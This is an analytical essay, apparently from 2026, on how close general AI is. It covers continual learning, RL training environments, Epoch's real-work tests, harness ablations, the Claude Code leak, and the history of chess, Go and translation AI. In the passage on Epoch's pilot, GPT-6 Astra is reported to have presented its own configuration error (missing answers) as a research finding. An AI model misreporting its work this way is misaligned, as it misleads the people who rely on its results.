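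Companies also need sales before any better learner arrives. Patel regards the range of skills they buy as revealing, because automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. But slides bring in customers, whose money pays for research. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a year's spending of $1 billion on environments would equal about 6% of one quarter's revenue. If the environments bring in enough business to cover their cost within a year, buying them makes sense even for a company that expects a human-like learner in two years, or one that doesn't know when to expect it.

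The spending is therefore weak evidence about timing. It suggests that the companies did not expect training environments to become useless within months, which is compatible with general AI arriving in 2028 or in 2045. The claim about company-specific skills is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Does practice on some tasks carry over to others?

Patel assumes that companies are adding separate skills. Mechanize's founders argued in 2025 that enough varied practice would eventually produce a general ability, as had happened with text. Developers used to train each language model further for a particular task. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on much more text of more varied kinds, could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

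Mechanize's founders estimated that reinforcement learning had not yet been tried on the scale of ordinary language training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of uninterrupted work at five minutes each. Mechanize thought that matching the computing budgets of ordinary language training would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years, some 1,700 times as long. If this is right, the trade in training environments is one way of building a general learner, and its growth is little evidence of how far away one is.

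Experiments on smaller models show that reinforcement learning in one subject carries over to others only partially and unevenly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other subjects, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those subjects directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, which includes much more mathematics, code and science than the other three. The gains from reinforcement learning seem to spread most easily to subjects already covered in a model's earlier training, which do not include a company's private procedures.

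The training method also matters. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained versions of the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The versions that learned from scored attempts also improved in other subjects, whereas those that imitated worked solutions often lost general abilities. Millidge's comparison with expert systems therefore fits models that imitate expert examples better than models that practice in environments.

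Both experiments used problems much shorter than a working day, so they cannot establish whether a model would learn an unfamiliar job. People who build environments also report uneven results. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer to different abilities as well as other tasks do.

Patel had another reason to doubt that practice would lead to generality. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* responded that such estimates relied on limited data and that reinforcement learning had probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

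By September 2026, researchers were trying to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than most of them had expected. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together Millidge, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge argued that an earlier stage of training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning already takes a model about 80% of the way, so reinforcement learning only has to refine what is there. O'Neill added that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that practice on shorter tasks also helps with longer ones.

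Robotics may soon provide a test outside language. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, one of Patel's two tasks will have been automated without the learner he thought robotics needed.

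### Learning on the job in 2026

In December 2025 Patel predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be progress but fall well short of human ability. Cursor's coding model, Composer, fits that description fairly well. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests an updated version every five hours, releases it if it does better on internal benchmarks and discards it otherwise. This is much faster than training a new model every few months. But all customers share a single model, so the process doesn't teach it how one particular firm works.

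Training a model for a single firm is harder. Zhang reports O'Neill's explanation that after hundreds of small updates, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens both when the model imitates examples and when it learns from a stronger model's corrections of its attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of the old abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge described a tension between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability. A model that developers keep updating eventually stops improving, and they have to train a new one from scratch.

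The three researchers expected updates to become weekly, then daily, then hourly, at which point they said continual learning would count as solved. On this view, continual learning would come from speeding up existing engineering. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a different design, and he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though the cure is still a research goal.

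Epoch AI has tested how far models get with real work without this ability. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average, 65%. The points they missed may be the hardest ones, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automating the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that a supervisor would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes.

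Some of the failures were the kind Patel describes. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer at Epoch made a clean and simple one. Other failures involved judgement more than learning. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

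A second round in November included newer models, and again none of the six met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that in research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. Two of the Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

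These results support Patel's view that benchmarks exaggerate how much of a job a model can do. They also show the gap closing without a model that learns like a human. The top average rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, though a change in the tasks between rounds could explain part of the rise. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But Epoch is a small organisation whose staff know AI unusually well, and 11 tasks cannot represent knowledge work in general.

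How close the model is to general AI depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls it "almost" general AI, which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Patel measures usefulness by revenue. He wrote in 2025 that the laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low for models that could replace knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If they earn $30 trillion, four orders of magnitude less is $3 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to $68 billion a year, so for this one company the gap has shrunk to a factor of about 440, or between two and three orders of magnitude. Patel had expected the industry to earn hundreds of billions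 by 2030, and it may reach that level sooner.

He rejects the usual excuse that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and that a general AI should fit in even more easily. But revenue is an imperfect measure of ability for another reason. If an AI system does $100 worth of work for $1, its maker takes in only 1% of the wages it replaces. A 440-fold gap between wages and revenue could therefore remain even when models do a significant share of the work.

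### Could AI research supply the missing ability?

Even if general AI must learn on the job and current models cannot, it could still arrive soon if narrower systems automated AI research and discovered how to build such a learner. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". People had looked for the algorithm for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it.

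Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had changed his mind. He says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027. AI systems had begun to solve famous problems in mathematics by persistently trying and combining known ideas, without much ability to ask new questions. Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better, because a laboratory mainly wants a method that works and doesn't need a deep theory of why.

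Patel (2026) has not withdrawn his claim about what models lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve great mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". But he no longer infers from a missing ability that general AI is far off. AI research has many results that a program can measure, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second comes close to measuring the ability he says is missing. A system that is good at improving such scores could therefore find a better way to learn before it can learn well itself.

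Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is choosing measures that models cannot game and building the data and environments behind them. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for general text and images. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which don't require AI researchers to have expertise in other fields. But the study covered public datasets for the first stage of training, so it doesn't show that AI researchers could do without the doctors and other experts who write tasks for the later stages.

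Others who expect general AI soon argue that a missing idea would delay it by less than the field's slow history suggests. As long as larger models and more practice tasks keep improving AI, companies have limited reason to look hard for a new method. If those gains ran out, they could move thousands of researchers and vast amounts of computing power to the search, with AI systems to help. But money and effort don't guarantee a discovery by any particular date. O'Neill warned in the September discussion that further progress might depend on a fundamentally new method that existing AI can't invent.

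The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Erdil's company sells training environments and has argued that they can lead to generality. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts in every field before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

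## Why might general AI itself be built from tricks?

Patel says current models can't learn on the job. Brandon Wilson's essay *Schleppy AGI* (December 2025) argues that engineers may be able to build this ability from existing parts, namely retrieval of stored documents, written notes and periodic fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples). None of these learns the way a person does, but Wilson thinks the combination may be good enough. Older versions of the "made of tricks" reading apply the same idea to intelligence as a whole, and they lead to very different dates for general AI.

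### Memory made of several parts

Wilson points out that human memory is itself several mechanisms. The case of Henry Molaison supports this. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. Since the brain keeps skills and events in partly separate systems, having separate stores doesn't prove that an AI system lacks something essential.

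Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already works much like this. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes three layers of memory: a short index that always stays in the context window and holds only pointers, separate files of notes that load when needed, and logs of earlier work that the agent can search for particular lines. According to *Dive into Claude Code*, a guide from the research group VILA-Lab, a language model reads the headers of the note files and picks up to five files. An unreleased feature called autoDream would merge duplicate notes and remove contradictions.

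Storage space is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic's models of early 2026 could take in about a million tokens at once. An agent that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes a day would fill only half of that in a year of 250 working days. In the cases of Luna and Meiklejohn's programming agent, the information was stored, but the system failed to act on it.

Some knowledge also can't be written down in notes. Patel's biologist probably couldn't write down everything she uses to recognize a dot as a macrophage. In Wilson's assembly, the model would have to learn such knowledge through fine-tuning, which is the least finished of the three parts. O'Neill describes this problem in models that lose old abilities after hundreds of small updates.

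If Wilson is right, general AI doesn't have to wait for a new learning algorithm and could arrive as soon as engineers get the existing parts to work well together. He cites IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a precedent. Researchers could test his view by giving a new employee and an agent with an assembled memory the same unfamiliar job for several months. He would be wrong if the agent soon stopped improving while the employee kept improving, and neither better notes nor more frequent fine-tuning helped, because the assembly would be missing something that people have.

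### Many tools, and how long they take to build

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson said he thinks intelligence consists mostly of many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason to expect mental tools to be different. He said that organisms and industries improve through many small things, though academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple essences.

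Hanson gave insects as an example. He doubted that anyone could build a machine to solve all the small, messy problems an insect solves, even though AI researchers might say they can reproduce the core functions of its brain. He reasoned that much of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many little things robustly in complicated surroundings.

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, because a field that advances in small steps is unlikely to cover the remaining distance in one leap. But the date also depends on how quickly researchers build the tools. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI needs 10,000 tools and researchers now finish 100 a year. At a constant rate, that takes a century, but if the rate doubles every two years, it takes about ten years. Someone who shares Hanson's view of what intelligence is made of could accept either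 date.

AI may be gaining new tools faster than it was in 2019. Translation, summarising and programming used to be separate research problems with separate systems, and a language model now learns all three in one training run. Hanson could still call them many tools, but a single process now produces many of them at once. This makes his estimate of a century much harder to defend than his view that intelligence is built from many tools.

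Hanson also said he would change his view of intelligence itself if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Large-scale language training is an obvious candidate, though Hanson would expect even a big idea to need many small ones before it works. Important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would also change his view, but he thinks the research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements instead.

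### Services and networks of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes general ability as belonging to a growing collection of separate AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can extend itself to tasks that nobody planned for. Learning happens during development, and a service need not learn while doing its job.

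The AI researcher who told Patel's biologist "we could easily train for that" was making this argument on a small scale. Patel's objection applies here too, because a development service would have to build each small skill about as quickly as a person can explain it to a colleague. If each new service still takes days of specialists' time, Drexler's collection of services cannot replace a learner. His view would also be much weaker if one general model beat the specialised services at most tasks for the same price.

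AI products in 2026 only partly fit Drexler's account. Companies sell AI as many separate services, but these often run on the same few general models. Versions of Claude, for example, run both a shop in San Francisco and a programming tool. Drexler's account also doesn't imply a date for general AI. General ability would grow in stages as people automate AI development.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build on Drexler's model. They argue that general AI, which they define as AI able to do any task that people can routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents that trade and cooperate. In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and has a second find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse trends, and the first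 writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

The argument that general AI will be built from tricks is largely economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers then build harnesses with knowledge of one field, which often makes the agents worse in others, and the agents become specialists. Shared protocols let these agents find each other and exchange work.

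When general AI arrives would therefore depend on adoption as well as research. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse as long as fitting agents into a business is expensive. Common standards could then make the network grow very quickly. A better coordinating agent could also cause a sudden jump in capability, even if the specialist agents stayed the same. Because no single system would cross a threshold, people might not recognise general AI when it arrived.

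The weak point is the coordinator. A fixed recipe is enough to split up a financial report, but for arbitrary work the coordinating agent has to understand the request, divide it sensibly, choose helpers and notice when their results are wrong. An agent that can do all this in any field already has much of the generality that the network was supposed to provide. Errors also compound as work passes between agents. If a report took four steps and each was correct 95% of the time, the whole report would be correct only about 81% of the time.

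Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that, across a wide range of fields, routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. A fair version of this test would give the best single member the same tools and as much computation as the whole group. If that member did as well as the group on most tasks, it would mean the ability came from the model and dividing the work added little.

Evidence that meets this standard is scarce. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with parallel helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation of research tasks, but the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, also point out that the single agent was a simple baseline, not an optimised one.

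The patchwork can also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as general AI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and gave humans only narrow or physical tasks. Andon Market similarly has an AI manager and human shop staff, but it doesn't meet even this weaker standard because Andon Labs set the goal.

### The Claude Code leak

Another version of the argument concerns the kinds of parts general AI needs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are too unreliable on their own, so engineers must combine them with symbolic code, which follows explicit rules. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI. In spring 2026 Marcus found an example in one of the most successful AI products.

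On 30 March, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and by mistake included a file that let anyone reconstruct the source. Chaofan Shou found the file and posted the code, more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said no customer data or credentials had leaked, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. The line count depends on what is included, and Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, gives 163,318 lines for the same version.

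In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus focused on a 3,167-line stretch of the Claude Code file print.ts, which he called the kernel. It has 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do next, nested up to 12 deep. Marcus compared it to the classical AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. In his reading, Anthropic wrote explicit rules because a language model is too erratic for patterns that have to be right, and Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

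He called Claude Code's symbolic code "a mess" and described its hybrid design as the first step in a longer effort to build systems with explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world. He didn't present it as nearly general AI. His argument includes no date for general AI, but it implies that larger models alone won't achieve it and that money spent only on scaling is partly wasted.

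The file he chose is a poor example. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, by 0xlumos, locates the core loop in another file, query.ts, which serves both interactive and automated sessions. According to a programmer quoted by the company NineTwoThree, the long function in print.ts includes an agent run loop, but also code that handles user interruptions and limits on how often the program may send requests. Almost any large networked program has to handle interruptions and request limits.

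XCON's if-then rules held knowledge of its task, but a branch that responds to an interruption contains no knowledge of how to repair a program. The length of code isn't a sign of its importance either. Vaughan counts 5,005 lines in a single interface component, so by that measure the interface would be a better candidate for the kernel.

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the paper that VILA-Lab's guide accompanies, reaches a similar conclusion about the program as a whole. It describes the core as a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and repeats. Most of the code is in the systems around this loop, including permissions, compression of long conversations, extensions and storage of past sessions.

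A widely repeated figure is that only 1.6% of Claude Code's source code, about 8,200 of 512,000 lines, is AI decision logic. Greyling, in *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, attributes the figure to a community estimate. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure how much of the agent's ability comes from the model, because the count excludes the model's billions of weights, which run on a server.

The people who built Claude Code give most of the credit to the model. *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, vladg's summary of an interview with the program's creator, Boris Cherny, and his colleague Cat Wu, describes it as a thin JavaScript wrapper with no secret technique. Another set of notes, *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, summarises his advice as "The product is the model." Greyling draws the opposite lesson from the leaked code. He argues that "The harness is the product" because,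 as the leading models become more alike, the differences between products come from the software around them.

Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic earns its money from the model, and Greyling works for Kore.ai, which sells software for building agents.

### Does the software count as part of the intelligence?

Marcus has a better argument than the one about print.ts. When a model writes and runs a program, an interpreter carries out the instructions by exact rules. This way, a model that has trouble multiplying two long numbers can get the right answer every time. Marcus says that, in this sense, symbolic AI does an important part of the work.

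Whether that makes the interpreter part of the system's intelligence depends on the definition. Patel's standard concerns the work a system can do, so everything that contributes to the work counts, including permission checks, since many employers would refuse to use an agent that might delete their files. Chollet's standard depends on who supplied the knowledge. The interpreter holds no knowledge of the particular task, and the model wrote the program, so the credit belongs mostly to the model. A hand-written procedure for repairing one type of bug would instead contain the designers' knowledge.

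The term neurosymbolic can also become too broad to be useful. A chatbot with a login page combines a neural network with explicit rules, but nobody would expect the password check to improve its reasoning. Marcus's view is relevant to general AI only if hand-written code does some of the reasoning a task requires.

Claude Code sometimes uses a neural network for jobs that engineers could have written rules for. A model chooses which notes to load, and in one permission mode a model also judges whether an action is safe.

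### What happens when engineers take the parts away

Successful systems have many parts, which supports all these versions. But having many parts is evidence only that someone found them worth adding. To learn whether they are necessary, researchers have to remove them and see what the system can still do.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with programming agents. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, with tests that check whether the agent's change works. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, with specialised tools, long instructions and automatic compression of the conversation. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and doesn't manage its context. Barbaste and colleagues put its core at about 100 lines of code.

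The table shows the share of tasks each combination solved in its first run on the larger of two task sets. That set has 445 scorable tasks, and the Claude Opus 5.5 row covers the 391 that all three harnesses completed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
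| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Changing the model made a difference of more than 20 points. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes, but so did rerunning the same harness. If a company tried a new harness once and saw a gain of a few points, the gain could easily have been due to chance.

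Some combinations did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, and the deficit coincided with replies that hit the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. One missing fix can therefore matter a good deal, but which fix matters depends on the model.

Other experiments have found larger effects. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. But one of those harnesses went from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it fully to the benchmark, so the spread partly reflects how well each harness fitted the test. Liu and Han also cite a context-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens. Such tools seem to help most when the model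 can take in little text at once.

These results are awkward for Marcus because hundreds of thousands of lines of ordinary code added almost nothing to the share of problems solved. Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven harnesses and found that most of the code in the commercial systems serves safety, user experience and extensions rather than problem solving. About three fifths of OpenCode consists of its apps and interfaces.

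A model still needs a minimal harness. Even mini-SWE-agent supplies a loop and a command line, without which a model could describe a repair but not make one. The other parts seem individually replaceable. In Versolexis' *inside claude code with its creator boris cherny*, an interview transcript, Cherny says that no part of Claude Code was around six months earlier. A piece of code that the team keeps rewriting is unlikely to be essential, although the job it does may be.

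Marcus would be wrong about general AI if a model run in a loop with access to a command line became reliable across most kinds of work and wrote any code it needed itself. If hand-written reasoning code kept producing gains that larger models couldn't match, he would be right.

The experiment has little bearing on Wilson's argument. Each attempt started from scratch, so notes from earlier sessions could not help, and only three of the problems would take a person more than four hours. A comparable test of his view would remove the notes from an agent that had been doing the same job for three months.

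A system can also have many useful parts without being general. XCON had thousands of rules and could still only configure computers. One way to test for generality is to choose a set of new jobs, keep them secret until the system is finished, and then count how many new parts each job requires. If the number falls as the collection of parts grows, the old parts are helping with new jobs. If it stays the same, the collection has grown without becoming more general. Waymo's record is mixed, with quicker launches in new cities but repeated repairs to its freeway driving.

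## Have earlier tricks lasted, or have general methods replaced them?

Removing parts from a program shows what it needs today. We can look at the history of AI to see whether such parts stay necessary over time. In several fields, engineers built a system around their knowledge of one task, and other researchers later competed with it using a more general method.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

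The best-known account of this history comes from Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who now wants to build agents that learn continuously. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that the most effective methods were ultimately general ones that could make use of more computation. He based this on four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
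2. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies far more computation through search and learning.

Search means trying many possible moves or solutions and comparing the results, and learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton argues that computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to make progress. Over a longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't.

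His criticism applies to task-specific tricks. He recommends search and learning, which help with many tasks. He also accepts that modern vision networks have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

Sutton writes that general methods win "eventually" and "in the long run", but he doesn't say when. His most specific claim about timing is that vastly more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. A hand-built system that stays ahead therefore can't refute him, because he can always answer that general methods need more time. This makes his essay a poor basis for a forecast, even if he is right that general methods eventually win.

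The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. Convolution, for example, works because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

### Chess

A chess program needs a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which judges the positions the search reaches. Sutton presents the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov as a triumph of massive search over human knowledge. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes a machine that relied on both. It had 480 special chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. The chips also recognised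 about 8,000 features of a position, most of which the team created or tuned by hand. One feature, which the team considered critical in the second game, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn of its own side if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Grandmasters also prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions.

Some of this knowledge was awkward to add. An earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise when the two sides had bishops on opposite colours, which makes a draw more likely. The team added what they called a software "band-aid", which slowed the machine and caused errors where the software search met the hardware.

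Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. Campbell and colleagues decided its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so nobody can say how much of Deep Blue's win in the rematch came from chess knowledge and how much from computing power.

The strongest chess programs relied on hand-made evaluation for another 20 years. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how the game will end. AlphaZero plays against itself, using the network to guide a search. Training then adjusts the network's estimates to match the moves the search preferred and the game's final result. A better network improves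 the search, which produces better training examples.

AlphaZero started from random play, with only the rules of chess built in. It overtook Stockfish, a leading hand-built engine, after four hours of training, in which DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned evaluation of positions made up for a search nearly 900 times slower. Critics objected that the match settings handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

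*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first proof that a program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero's design only partly took over chess. In September 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, an idea that came from shogi programmers, and the Chessprogramming Wiki records a huge jump in playing strength. Stockfish dropped its hand-made evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory. But according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), version 17 still used alpha-beta, the kind of search that hand-built engines had always used.

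This combination still leads. According to the 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19, the engine consistently wins the top championships. Its developers still design some of the network's inputs, such as features for pairs of pawns. They train the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's principles. Leela lost the final of most of the major tournaments that Stockfish's developers listed when they released version 16.

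### Go and the AlphaGo Zero dispute

Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. Programs that combined hand-made features with random simulated games reached a strong amateur level but did not improve beyond it. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo still relied on human knowledge. One of its networks first learned to imitate expert moves, its inputs included hand-made features, and it evaluated positions partly through fast simulated games.

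AlphaGo Zero used none of these (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, October 2017). Its only input was the stones on the board, and it learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives DeepMind's Elo ratings, which help to show where the improvement came from. A player with a 200-point lead on this scale wins about 75% of the time.

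| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only another 327. Most of the improvement therefore came from better learning, with the human knowledge still in place. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

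Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve. Hanson's view of intelligence as many tools implied that no single laboratory could quickly produce all the knowledge and components an AI system needs. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that people had built up Go knowledge over centuries, and DeepMind discarded it all and built a stronger program. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if even general AI would need many parts from many suppliers, a narrow system should have needed them too.

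Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and they far exceed human ability at their specific tasks. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, so he considered one more to be little evidence about general AI. He thought the best evidence would be how complex a system has to be to do well at a wide range of tasks, and he agreed with a commenter that it would matter if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex.

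Hanson was right that Go is very different from the wider economy. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, an exact score at the end of every game and unlimited practice, none of which an agent running a shop would have. But some of the evidence he asked for has since arrived. Language models went from writing short passages to programming and proving theorems while the basic design of their networks changed fairly little, which supports Yudkowsky. The training environments and software around the models grew more elaborate over the same years, so Hanson can still point to growing complexity in the whole system.

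### Machine translation

Translation is closer to ordinary office work than Go is, and engineers have replaced its leading method several times. Early systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. From the early 2000s, the best systems were phrase-based. They learned short phrases and their likely translations by matching words in large collections of translated text. Separate components then scored the choice of phrases, the word order and how natural the result sounded. Google Translate, launched in 2006, worked this way.

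In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network to read a whole English sentence and write it in French. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based product with a neural one. In Google's own comparisons on simple sentences, human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average than with the phrase-based system. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000.

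The phrase-based product had lasted ten years when a neural system replaced it, only two years after the first strong neural results. The neural system also used tricks, including a formula that penalised a translation for leaving part of the original sentence untranslated.

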